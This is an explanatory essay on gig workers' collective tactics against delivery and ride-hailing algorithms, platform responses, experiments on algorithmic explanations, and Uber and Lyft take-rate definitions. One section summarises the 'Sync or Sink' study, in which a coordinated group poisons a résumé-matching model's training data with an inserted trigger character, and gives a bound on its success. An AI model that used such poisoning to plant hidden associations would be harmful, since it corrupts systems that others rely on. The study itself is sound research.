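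The Lyft driver who went offline at traffic signals to reset his search radius had no such margin for error, because his tactic relied on one particular rule. If that rule did not exist, he would just have been offline for a few seconds.

Creating a shortage doesn't guarantee higher pay, though. Platforms can cap what they offer or cancel orders that nobody takes. Drivers may not receive all of a fare increase, since some platforms, including Uber in the UK, now set fares and pay separately. When the tactic does work, passengers may bear the cost, including someone who has just landed at midnight with no other way home and isn't responsible for what Uber pays its drivers.

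### What happens when members slip up

Large groups rarely follow a plan perfectly. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this matters when people try to influence a machine-learning system by changing the data it learns from. In the experiments, a group tries to teach a false association to a system that matches résumés to careers. Members are supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words so that the system links this pattern with a chosen career, but some use the wrong character or put it in the wrong places.

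In some cases these mistakes cut the group's success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. Having a larger group didn't always make up for them. A group that supplied 0.25% of the data, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group twice as large in which 40% made mistakes.

Karan and colleagues also prove a minimum success rate for such a group. For a system that learns its data perfectly, and when members can change both the text and the label the system learns from, it is:

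success ≥ 1 − (M ÷ C) × overlap × conflict − B

C is the share of all users who carry out the plan correctly, and M is the share who make mistakes. Overlap is how often the mistaken version still looks like the intended signal. Conflict is how strongly the mistaken versions that do look like it point the system towards a different answer. B covers similar interference from people outside the group and is small when the signal is rare. If mistakes never look like the signal, overlap is zero, and the people who make them waste their effort but do no damage.

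Suppose that 30% of users join in, and that overlap and conflict are both 0.25. With the small background values that Karan and colleagues used in their illustration, the guaranteed success rate is about 94% if half the group gets the plan right, and about 44% if only one member in ten does.

These results don't apply directly to refusing deliveries, which is a different kind of action. But mistakes could do even more damage there, because one driver who accepts a low-paying order ends the bidding for it. Suppose every driver in the DoorDash model is a member, but each has a 10% chance of accepting an offer below $7 whenever they see one, perhaps because they need the money that evening. An order then has only a 28% chance of being refused 12 times in a row, and average pay is $5.61 per order instead of $7.

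### How platforms close the gaps

Managers have to form theories about workers, much as workers form theories about the app. Dasgupta et al. conducted 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers, who had worked for 10 food and grocery delivery platforms between them. Dasgupta et al. divide the platforms' reactions into noticing, framing and acting.

Managers said they often noticed workers' tactics by luck, and sometimes only after a week or two. They rarely saw couriers in person and relied on odd patterns in the data, such as someone completing unusually many orders in a short time. When only a few couriers use a tactic, it can go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary deliveries. Managers discovered some tactics only after couriers across a whole market had adopted them and the platform's performance figures had shifted. Telling other workers about a loophole therefore lets more people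 benefit from it, but also makes it easier for managers to notice.

Framing means deciding what the pattern represents. When couriers kept rejecting orders to get a higher fee, one manager saw a badly designed system that people were misusing. The same manager said that if workers went on strike without notice, the company might assume a competitor was paying more. Managers sorted what they found into gaming, fraud and industrial action, and withdrawing labour could count as either gaming or industrial action. Their data doesn't always include the workers' reasons. When Levy declined a $3.50 order in front of a reporter, the app made him choose a reason from a list that didn't include "not enough money".

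When some workers resist, the platform's response can affect everyone who works for it. After couriers rejected orders to push up fees, one platform capped its offers at £45 and told customers that no riders were available if an order had gone unaccepted for more than 15 minutes. The cap also applied to couriers who had never rejected an order for this reason. When some couriers disguised their location, honest ones also had to accept closer tracking. Dasgupta et al. argue that workers who exploit a gap in the software are in effect testing it for the company without pay.

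Platforms don't close every loophole, however. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 the company knew about a lot of fraud, but that nobody cared because the business was growing. A courier whose trick worked throughout those years might have concluded that he had outwitted the algorithm, when the company had other priorities.

Managers said strikes cost little. One estimated that a strike just before Valentine's Day had cost the company about 13,000 (no currency given) and called this "peanuts". When couriers are scarce, some platforms automatically show customers fewer restaurants. One platform also stopped updating its software during strikes so that nobody could attribute a crash to the strikers.

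Even so, another manager said that no automated system could fix a collective decision to stop work, and that the company was open to talking to unions that wanted to work with it. Dasgupta et al. suggest that strikes may be more effective than covert tactics at winning talks and concessions. This is plausible, but the evidence is managers' accounts of their own companies, and managers have reasons to play down the damage from strikes and present their employers as willing to listen. The study doesn't compare what workers gained from each approach.

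Another advantage of an ordinary strike is that workers don't need a theory of the algorithm. Couriers can stop work over low pay even if they are completely wrong about how the app calculates it.

### Which mistakes workers can afford

It matters first who loses if the theory is wrong. When a driver accepts a bad job because she fears a penalty that doesn't exist, she bears the whole loss and the platform still gets its delivery. When drivers in a small town refuse low-paying orders together, much of the loss falls on the company and its customers. But in a town with too many drivers, those who refuse could lose half their pay. If a tactic leads to a fee ceiling, couriers who had no say in the tactic also lose money.

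A mistaken theory also does less harm when workers' plans don't depend on exactly how the algorithm works. A driver who obeys an imagined rule for fear of a penalty gains nothing if there is no penalty. Withdrawing labour can work as long as the platform responds to the shortage in some way, and most platforms have a reason to respond because they lose business when meals go undelivered and passengers are stranded. Even then, a group of workers can be right that refusing jobs raises pay but wrong about who will receive it.

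Finally, workers need some way to find out that they are wrong. The driver who accepts everything gets no evidence about the penalty she fears. Members of #DeclineNow were better placed, because the next driver to see a declined order could report what it paid. Levy and Kanelopoulos had also hosted get-togethers at a casino for gig workers to compare experiences. But the group they founded suspended members who questioned the $7 rule, and Lee complained that the group presented claims as facts without backing them up. The suspensions may have helped keep the campaign united, but they also removed the people most likely to point out that the rule wasn't working in their town.

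## What experiments show about different kinds of explanation

A platform could correct many mistaken theories by explaining its decisions. DoorDash, for example, could have told drivers whether declining an order raises the next driver's offer. Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation, some on platform workers. Most of these experiments measured whether people accepted a decision or thought it was fair. Fewer checked whether the explanation helped people find a mistake.

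### Explaining decisions to couriers in China

Yang, Lu and Cooke (2025), in *Demystifying AI for the workforce*, ran an experiment with 1,107 workers from a major Chinese food-delivery platform. The workers responded to a scenario, not to a decision about their own accounts. The experiment compared counterfactual explanations with factual ones, and local explanations with global ones. For example, a local explanation might give the exact delay on a delivery, and a counterfactual one might describe a route that would have avoided the delay (Information Age, *AI bosses causing headaches for gig workers*).

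Workers accepted decisions more readily with counterfactual explanations than with factual ones, and with local explanations than with global ones. But an explanation that was both local and counterfactual increased acceptance less than those two results would suggest. A follow-up study with a simpler scenario confirmed the pattern.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. An experiment that splits 1,107 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.17 standard deviations, so the effects could be real but too small to matter much to a courier.

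The result for the combination is also easy to misread. Suppose workers rate their acceptance at 4.0 out of 7 after a global factual explanation, and at 4.5 after either a local factual or a global counterfactual one. If the two gains added up, a local counterfactual explanation would score 5.0. A score of 4.7 would be lower than that but still the best of the four. A score of 4.2 would be worse than either the local factual or the global counterfactual explanation but better than the global factual one, and 3.8 would be the worst of all.

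Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that acceptance drops when a platform combines both, which fits 4.2 or 3.8. The lowest score is impossible, however, if the two positive results are averages across equally weighted groups, as they often are in experiments like this. Write GF for the average acceptance of global factual explanations, LC for local counterfactual ones, and so on. The two results are then:

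GC + LC > GF + LF (counterfactual beats factual)

LF + LC > GF + GC (local beats global)

Adding these and cancelling leaves LC > GF. On that reading, the combination did better than a general list of factors, even if it did worse than a simpler message.

Workers who accepted the platform's decisions also reported better relations with it. Yang and colleagues treat acceptance as the means by which explanations improve relations, but they varied the explanations, not acceptance, so the link between acceptance and good relations is correlational. A courier who already likes the platform may be more willing to accept its decisions.

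### Were the couriers overloaded?

Yang and colleagues explain the result with cognitive load theory, which holds that people can process only a limited amount of information at once. A courier who has to work out both why she got a penalty and how she could have avoided it may give up on both. This is plausible for someone riding through traffic. *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, the researchers' own summary for the Journal of Management Studies, argues that an explanation is too complex for the job if a courier can't digest it at a red light. But a platform can send the details after the shift, when the courier has time to read them.

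The combination could also disappoint for reasons other than overload. Its two parts overlap, because a courier who learns that she was twelve minutes late already knows that arriving on time would have avoided the penalty. There may also be a limit to how many people any explanation can persuade. If some couriers will never accept a pay cut, and one good explanation has persuaded most of the others, adding another can't persuade many more.

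Or perhaps more detail gives people more to disagree with. A courier who reads that another route would have saved twelve minutes may remember that the restaurant kept her waiting for fifteen. She would then reject the decision because she understood the explanation. Asking couriers to repeat the reason in their own words would help distinguish sceptical couriers from overloaded ones, since only the overloaded ones should get it wrong.

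The simpler scenario in the follow-up study did not reduce the problem, which is slight evidence against overload as the cause. But the explanations themselves may have been just as demanding.

In the pilot for *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 58 people five explanations of why a bank had refused a fictional home loan. One listed how much each factor had counted for or against the applicant, another was counterfactual, and a third combined the two. The combination came top for being understandable, for suggesting what to do next and for helping the applicant contest the decision. It was also the overall favourite of 43% of participants, while neither of its parts got more than 16%.

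So people don't always find this much information overwhelming. But the participants were not working in traffic, and they chose the explanation they preferred without having to show that they understood it. In the main study, 23 of the 134 people who received an explanation warned that more information could make an explanation harder to understand.

### A courier can accept a wrong decision

The Journal of Management Studies summary illustrates overload with two messages to a rider called Alex. The first attributes a lower rating to a 15% increase in "latency in the downtown zone" and an acceptance rate that "deviated from the optimal algorithm". The researchers recommend the second, "try to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds".

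The main problem with the first message is jargon. A plainer version might be "Your downtown deliveries took 15% longer than average, and you declined more orders than we expect." Alex could compare both claims with what happened on the road. The recommended message is easier to follow, but it gives an instruction without a reason. Alex couldn't tell from it whether the rating fell because of slow riding, a slow restaurant or a GPS fault. The messages in the experiment may have been more informative than this example, which the researchers wrote for a general audience.

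Their advice makes sense if the goal is acceptance, and they suggest that organisations treat explanations as "a management tool". But acceptance is a poor measure of oversight, because it rises whenever people stop objecting, even if they were right to object.

Suppose a platform penalises 100 couriers, and 20 of the penalties are mistakes. Without an explanation, 60% of couriers accept their penalty whether or not it is correct, so 8 of the 20 wrongly penalised couriers object. The table compares two explanations the platform could add.

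| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct penalties accepted (of 80) | 48 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong penalties accepted (of 20) | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Overall acceptance | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| Wrong penalties challenged | 8 | 4 | 16 |

Researchers who measured only overall acceptance would choose the persuasive explanation, although it halves the number of mistakes that couriers challenge. The informative explanation leads couriers to challenge four times as many wrong penalties as the persuasive one does, and fewer correct ones (8 instead of 16). To see this difference, researchers have to include some wrong decisions and report acceptance of those separately. Yang and colleagues compared kinds of explanation but did not compare right decisions with wrong ones.

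Platforms have their own reasons to want workers to accept decisions. Alexi Edwards, a courier and union delegate in Australia, told Information Age that DoorDash's support chatbot steers workers towards accepting the loss of an order without pay, in return for an unaffected completion rate, and makes it hard to reach a human. DoorDash did not respond by the publication's deadline. If Edwards is right, a courier who gives up at that point would appear satisfied in the acceptance figures.

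Wording can also change how much workers rely on a system without making the system more accurate. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. Hedged language made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when they didn't trust it much, which could be useful if the estimates are good.

### Does an explanation make a decision seem fairer?

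The main study by Yurrita and colleagues separated the effects of an explanation from those of human oversight and a chance to appeal. They analysed online responses from 267 people, who each read about a bank refusing a loan to Kim, a fictional applicant. Kim wanted the loan for a house in some versions and for a holiday in others. Some participants saw how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result, while others saw only which information the bank had requested. The researchers also varied whether an employee reviewed cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could appeal, either by sending more information or by asking for a new human decision.

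Explanations had a large effect on how fair people thought the information was, accounting for 22% of the variation in those ratings after excluding variation due to the other factors. The chance to appeal accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings of the procedure. Human oversight made no detectable difference to ratings of the procedure, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. The oversight was occasional review of uncertain cases, and people might react differently if a human made every decision.

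Ratings of the procedure predicted ratings of overall fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27). This is a correlation between answers from the same people, but it is a reason to doubt that a better explanation can make up for a missing appeal process.

Even when Kim could appeal, people didn't think Kim had much say in the bank's decision, though they could see that the bank might correct it. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express a view at −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 when Kim could contest the initial decision and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new decision-maker. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the result also stayed below zero.

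Explanations did not make the appeal option more valuable to participants, perhaps because they only judged a description of an appeal process and didn't have to write an appeal. In a real appeal, Kim would need to know which fact or rule to challenge. A courier in Florence who can't connect a thumbs down to an order doesn't know what to challenge.

Explaining more of the algorithm doesn't always make it seem fairer. *Transparency Fallacy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 234 people did short tasks on a mock labour platform. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had chosen their tasks, but everyone got the same ones. One group saw how long each task took and how many points it earned, another read a description of how the algorithm worked, a third got both, and a fourth got neither.

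People who saw the times and points rated the rewards fairer (3.85 out of 5) than the group that saw neither (3.48). The description of the algorithm barely changed how fair people thought the information was (3.19 compared with 3.17). The group that got both kinds of information rated the information highest, at 3.61, but the overall difference between the four groups was not statistically significant. Again, there was no sign that combining two kinds of information put people off.

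The times and points may have worked better because they let people compare their effort with their reward, which a general description did not. But the algorithm was imaginary, so there were no real errors to find, and the study can't show whether either kind of information would have helped people find one.

### What surveys of gig workers add

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The double-edged sword effect of algorithmic transparency*, studied how transparency relates to gig workers' disengagement from their work. They distinguish transparency of purpose (what the algorithm is for) from transparency of process (how it reaches decisions). They use the job demands–resources model, in which some features of a job help people cope and others add to the strain. Transparency could do either, since a courier who learns how Glovo calculates her excellence score can plan her week better but also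 has four numbers to worry about. Disengagement is a different outcome from oversight, though, because a courier can work enthusiastically without knowing whether her pay is right.

A second study suggests that workers do worst when they only partly understand how an algorithm oversees them. For *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 delivery, ride-hailing and logistics workers in India. They examined how supportive practices such as training and fair pay relate to performance through workers' belief that the platform is committed to them long term. This indirect relationship was about half as strong among workers who felt a moderate amount of algorithmic control (0.041) as among those who felt little (0.088) or a lot (0.092). The researchers call the moderate level the "murky middle", where workers feel controlled but find the rules hard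 to interpret.

The survey did not test that interpretation directly. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that its questions about control mainly measured how intense the control felt, not how well workers understood it. A worker could feel moderately controlled by a system with perfectly clear rules. The result also concerns how strongly support and performance were related, not how well people performed, so workers who felt moderate control may have performed just as well as everyone else.

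The study is also correlational. Workers answered a single survey, and the researchers used machine learning to adjust for differences such as age, experience and platform, but they couldn't adjust for differences they didn't measure. For instance, a conscientious worker might rate both the platform's support and her own performance highly. The idea of a murky middle is worth testing, but it's not yet a reason to think a partial explanation is worse than none.

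### When explanations help people find errors

An older experiment came closer to measuring oversight. *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) tested four styles of explanation for Facebook's News Feed, the software that chooses which posts people see. All four made participants more aware of how the system worked, and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations helped less with judging whether the feed's output was correct or its behaviour sensible and consistent.

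This result may be too pessimistic about explanations at work, because a correct news feed is hard to define, whereas a courier often knows whether she delivered a meal on time. But she may not know whether the platform sent the right driver, and an explanation of the general rule would leave her with the same difficulty the Facebook users had.

More recent experiments measure error-finding directly by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong. The most encouraging result is in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They corrected 27.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw only its answer, and 47.5%, still less than half, when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, they also agreed with more of the AI's correct answers, 89.2%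 instead of 62.5%, so it did not just make them more sceptical or more trusting.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations led people to follow correct advice more often but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. The share of cases in which people either followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. Given the margin of error, the true figure with explanations could be roughly anywhere from 32% to 44%, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.

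The outcome was worse in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). People relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and their decisions got no more accurate. The persuasive explanation in the example of the 100 couriers follows the same pattern. The finding needs repeating because it comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers ran to make sense of their main results.

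The content of the explanation may account for some of these differences. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) used explanations that picked out the relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict or its level of certainty. People followed wrong advice about as often with these explanations as without them, whereas earlier fact-checking studies had found that smooth summaries could mislead people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, quotes a participant who said that reading the explanations sometimes helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic".

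An LSAT question also comes with everything a reader needs to check an answer. Perhaps, then, explanations help people find errors when they can compare the reasons with something else, and mislead them when all they can judge is whether the reasons sound good. The experiments used different tasks and different systems, so this is only a guess. If it is right, a courier would get more from "we recorded order 12 as fifteen minutes late" than from "your reliability has declined", because she could check the first against her messages and the restaurant's receipt. (A platform can also choose true facts that give a false impression.)

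*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to a wrong AI suggestion. With text explanations, people without AI experience switched 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. The experienced group switched more often when shown bar charts, at 59.0%. The researchers could not assign experience, so age, education or something else may explain the gap between the groups. Still, a platform that tests an explanation only on its own engineers could easily misjudge how couriers will respond.

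All these participants were taking advice, whereas a courier is usually subject to a decision. People with nothing at stake may agree too readily, but a courier who has just lost money has a reason to disagree and may reject a penalty even when it is correct. An explanation that works well for advice might therefore affect her differently, and finding out would require an experiment with both correct and incorrect penalties.

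### Testing whether people can predict a system

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two tests of how well people can predict an AI's decisions. In forward simulation, a person sees the details of a case and estimates what the AI will decide. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes one detail to get a different decision. For example, a courier in Florence could look at a colleague's record and estimate the excellence score, or work out how many more high-demand hours the colleague would need to reach 4.0.

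People can often predict some of a language model's answers without an explanation, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares their predictions on follow-up questions before and after they see the model's explanation. The improvement shows how much the explanation helped. If couriers predict 60% of an algorithm's decisions correctly without an explanation and 65% with one, the explanation has added five percentage points, however clear they say it was.

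This kind of test could reverse the ranking of Alex's two messages. A rider told to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds knows what to do for the next few minutes, but has learned nothing that would help them predict the effect of a slow delivery or a weekend off. The Journal of Management Studies summary mentions understanding as well as acceptance and trust, but the findings it reports, like those in the abstract, are mainly about acceptance and relations with the platform.

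### What people would need in order to object

The loan pilot offers a little evidence about which explanations help people contest a decision. Each participant chose the two explanations that would best show the applicant what to use in an appeal. The combination of factor weights and a counterfactual got 29% of the votes, followed by the weights alone (21%), a simple ranking of the factors (18%), a counterfactual alone (17%) and an example of a similar past case (15%). A counterfactual shows how to get a different result under the existing rule, which is less useful to someone who thinks the rule is wrong.

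Many participants did want to challenge the rule. When the researchers asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 mentioned the factors or their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI at all. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that people therefore need to know both how the system reached a result and why an organisation built and deployed it as it did. A Glovo courier, for example, would need to know the company's reasons for the weights in her score. She could then argue that those reasons were bad even if the company had applied its formula correctly.

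An individual explanation may not be enough for someone to challenge a decision. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people wanted help making sense of decisions together, support when challenging them, and a clear idea of who was responsible. In the usual experiment, each participant sees one explanation and then gives a rating, so participants can't compare their cases. Such experiments therefore can't show which explanations would help couriers discover that a score disadvantages some of them.

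The table organises these results by the five tasks, with acceptance and perceived fairness in a separate column. A dash means none of the results above covers that combination. The percentages in the "Contesting" column come from votes in the loan pilot, so they show what people expected to be useful in an appeal, not what worked.

| Explanation | Acceptance or perceived fairness | Predicting | Noticing errors | Diagnosing causes | Contesting | Checking together |
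|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Lower acceptance than local | — | Helped people judge a feed's bias, less so its correctness | — | 18% (ranking of factors) | — |
| Local and factual | Local raised acceptance compared with global | — | Mixed: people corrected 27.5% of AI mistakes without reasons and 47.5% with them in one experiment, but rejected 40.0% and 37.7% of wrong advice in another | — | 21% (factor weights) | — |
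| Counterfactual | Higher acceptance than factual | — | — | — | 17% | — |
| Local reasons plus a counterfactual | Smaller gain in acceptance than expected among couriers; information seemed fairer in the loan study | — | — | — | 29% | — |

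## Why a platform's own explanation needs checking

A platform benefits when a worker accepts a decision, because it avoids an appeal, and it also chooses which facts the worker sees. In the experiments on couriers and loans, researchers wrote the explanations and gained nothing if people accepted a decision, though acceptance was the measure of success in many of those experiments.

Workers may not notice what a company has left out of its explanation. When Uber was changing how it paid American drivers, its spokesperson listed factors that affected pay, including base fares, trip length and demand at the destination. According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), he did not respond to questions about whether the list was complete.

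A company may also believe it is helping. Lyft (2023) told officials in Minnesota that it highlighted drivers' weekly totals because the details of a single ride "can be misleading". For example, a driver sometimes earns more than the passenger pays. One odd ride proves little, but a weekly total makes it harder to spot the rides on which Lyft kept the most.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants its explanations to help doctors, because both want correct diagnoses. But a bank that has refused someone a loan does not want to give the applicant evidence of discrimination.

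People also have more reason to explain honestly when they expect to deal with each other again, because they would lose trust by giving a false explanation. A company may never deal with a worker again after explaining her deactivation, so it may have less reason to be honest with her. But she may tell other workers what it said, so concern for its reputation still gives the company some reason to be honest.

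### More than one correct answer

Even an honest company may have no single correct reason to give for a decision. Bordt and colleagues studied post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a complex model has made a decision. There is no unique way to divide responsibility for that decision among the model's inputs. One method measures how small changes to a person's details would alter the result, another compares the person with a reference group, and a third searches for a similar case that would have gone the other way. These methods are all reasonable but can give different answers.

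The researchers used four methods to explain a model's prediction about one person, which was based on 12 details. One method gave a large role to the first detail on the list, while another gave the largest role to the ninth.

Even if every company had to use the same method, each could still choose which explanation to give. In a set of credit records with 20 details per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations, or changes that would have reversed the decision, for each individual. The company also chooses the model, which affects what explanations are available. The researchers trained two kinds of model on these records. For a typical person about whom both models made the same decision, fewer than half of the changes that would have reversed one model's decision would also have reversed the other's.

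A company can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without lying. An outsider can't show that it chose wrongly, because there is no correct explanation to compare its choice with. It doesn't follow that any platform has done this.

A company has less choice in how it explains a simple system, but it still has some. The table illustrates this with the courier in Florence whose excellence score fell from 4.05 to 3.55. It uses the same invented figures as before and adds a comparison with couriers whose slightly higher scores let them book slots just before her.

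| Part of the score | Her score this week | Her score last week | Average of couriers just ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 1.80 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Customer feedback | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| High-demand hours | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| No-shows | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3.55 | 4.05 | 3.91 |

Feedback and high-demand hours account for the whole gap between the courier's score this week and last week. She trails the couriers just ahead of her only because she delivered fewer orders. A company that wants more deliveries might prefer to give her the second explanation. If she had the formula and all the figures, she could make both comparisons herself.

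American lenders have a similar choice when they explain why they refused someone credit. Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant either with people who only just qualified or with all applicants, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

### A deactivation with three causes

Sometimes a decision has several causes, each enough on its own. Suppose a platform closes a courier's account if her average rating falls below 4.6, if she fails two face checks in a month, or if three customers report missing food. One courier has a rating of 4.5, two failed checks and three reports. She has a screen recording of the app crashing during one of the checks, and a photo of one of the meals reported missing on the customer's doorstep. She has no evidence about her rating, because customers rate her anonymously.

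The platform tells her only that it closed her account because her rating was below 4.6. That reason is true, but it is also the one she will find hardest to contest. If she has six days to reply, as couriers in Florence did, she will probably spend them contesting the rating and never learn that her screen recording matters.

A counterfactual explanation might not help her either. She would still have lost her account with a rating of 4.7, or after correcting just one of the other two problems, because each of the three was sufficient and none was necessary. In general, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), necessary reasons may not exist, while sufficient reasons always do but can be numerous.

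Suppose she has a 90% chance of disproving the failed face checks, an 80% chance of disproving the reports and a 10% chance of overturning the rating. If a reviewer considers only the reason the platform gave, her chance of winning is 90% when the platform names the face checks and 10% when it names the rating.

Even if the platform listed all three reasons, she might not get her account back. She would have to disprove every one, and if her chances of disproving each are independent, she would have only about a 7% chance of success. But she would find out about the faulty face check, which may be affecting other couriers. A reviewer who saw that two of the three reasons were wrong might also check the rating more carefully. If the platform can instead add new reasons after she has answered the first, she can't know what she has to disprove.

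### Advice that may not work

Yang and colleagues recommended the message "accept the next two orders within 30 seconds" for a rider called Alex. It implies the counterfactual that Alex's rating will improve if Alex does this. Barocas and colleagues argue that such advice relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook, including that the person can make the change, that it won't cause problems elsewhere in their life, and that the rule will stay the same.

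Alex can accept an order by tapping a button, but can't make one come in, and may be riding through traffic when one does. Changing one thing can also affect another part of the score. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, someone who needs a higher income to qualify for a loan finds a better-paid job, but the lender also counts length of employment, which the new job resets to zero. Likewise, if Alex accepts two orders without checking the routes, both deliveries could be late and lower the rating again.

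The advice also ignores what Alex might have to give up. The next two orders might pay less than the fuel for them costs, or take Alex somewhere unsafe. Alex might also have to turn down a better order from another app. The company can't see all of these drawbacks, and it benefits from quick acceptance whatever happens to Alex. Even if avoiding a slow restaurant would improve the rating just as much, the company has a reason to recommend accepting orders instead.

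Finally, the rule may change before Alex benefits. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and may have to when borrowers act on earlier explanations. If a platform scores couriers against each other, as Glovo does, and gives them all the same advice, they may all accept orders faster without anyone's position improving.

Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, which the company must keep even if it has since changed its model. The platform would have to tell Alex how much the rating would rise, and then raise it by that amount once Alex had followed the message. Alex could check the result the same evening. The current message includes no such promise, so Alex could follow it, see no improvement and have no grounds for complaint.

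### One pay statement, three take rates

Platforms can also influence what workers conclude by choosing how to define a number. The National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American advocacy group, supports a bill that would cap take rates at 25%. Its fact sheet *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (Ocampo, 2025) examines a driver's weekly pay statement from Uber. Of every $100 that passengers paid, Uber attributed $45 to the driver, $17 to itself, and the other $38 to taxes and "operational expenses". These figures can give three different take rates.

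| Uber's cut | Divided by | Take rate |
|---|---|---|
| The $17 Uber attributed to itself | The $100 passengers paid | 17% |
| The $17 Uber attributed to itself | The $62 left after the other costs | 27% |
| The $55 the driver did not receive | The $100 passengers paid | 55% |

Ocampo argues for 55%. Drivers have expenses too, such as petrol and repairs, but Uber does not subtract these before calculating the driver's share.

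When Consumer Reports made a similar calculation, Uber replied in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that insurance should not count as part of its cut, because states require the insurance and the money is ultimately paid out. After adjusting for insurance, Uber puts its American take rate at about 20% and says it has been at that level for years. Uber says insurance made up 31% of the average fare in California and 14% in Colorado in December 2025.

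Uber has a point, because money it spends on insurance is not profit, and a driver working alone would also have to buy cover. But a passenger who wants to know how much of the fare reaches the driver needs the 45% figure. Neither side's take rate shows what the driver has left after buying petrol.

Different definitions may not explain the whole disagreement. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* describes a study in which Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. He found that Uber kept more than half the fare in some cities. Uber replied that it had kept 21% on average in the third quarter of 2025. Adding the insurance shares that Uber gives for Texas (15%) and Florida (17%) brings Uber's figure to 36% and 38%, still less than half. Taxes and other fees could account for some of the remaining gap, and the three drivers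 may not be typical.

A driver would have trouble settling this from a pay statement, because Uber groups insurance with "other operational expenses". The insurance charge may also need explaining. An article republished by Consumer Watchdog, another American advocacy group, reports that the charge varied between identical routes and that Uber's reply to Sherman did not address the variation.

Different documents can show different earnings for the same driver. Drivers Union points out that, for tax purposes, Uber counts everything passengers paid as the driver's "gross earnings". The driver in Ocampo's example would therefore have gross earnings of $100 on a tax document and $45 on the weekly statement.

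### When the definition changes

Lyft used to guarantee drivers at least 70% of what passengers paid each week after external fees (*Earnings you can count on*). Lyft (2024) reported that drivers had received about 88% on average the previous year, but that in any given week about 15 in 100 had received less than 70%.

In May 2026 Lyft replaced this guarantee with a cap on its own fee, which can't exceed 30% of everything passengers pay in a month. The two promises can produce quite different minimums, though they sound alike. Suppose passengers pay $100, of which $37 goes on insurance, taxes and government fees and $3 on card processing. If card processing used to count as an external fee, the old guarantee gave the driver at least 70% of the remaining $60, or $42. Under the new cap, Lyft's fee includes card processing and can reach $30, which leaves the driver as little as $33.

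A monthly calculation also lets weeks with low fees offset weeks with high fees. If a driver's passengers pay the same total each week and Lyft's fee is 45%, 25%, 25% and 20% over four weeks, the monthly fee is just under 29% and the driver gets nothing back. A weekly cap would have returned part of the first week's fee.

Lyft says in *An update for drivers* (2026) that it made the change because drivers found the old breakdown confusing, and acknowledges that some may see different adjustments. Patil, the executive who runs Lyft's marketplace, writes in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing* (2026) that Lyft's fee averages about 14%, well below the cap. Most drivers may therefore never need the new guarantee, but those who do can't easily compare it with the old one.

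A definition can also be clear but explain very little. Lyft's *New York Earnings Notice* defines the variable part of its fee as whatever remains of the passenger's payment after the driver's fare and several other items. A driver can check the subtraction but can't learn from it why Lyft chose that fare.

### What makes an explanation easier to check

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) show in *The Bouncer Problem* that a user can't tell whether a remote service's explanation is true from that single explanation alone. Workers need something to compare it with, and other workers' explanations are a good start. If a platform tells one courier that it closed her account because of five late deliveries, and a colleague with six still has his account, lateness can't be the only factor. This doesn't prove that the platform lied, because the colleague may differ in some way that neither of them knows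 about, but they can now ask the platform why it treated them differently.

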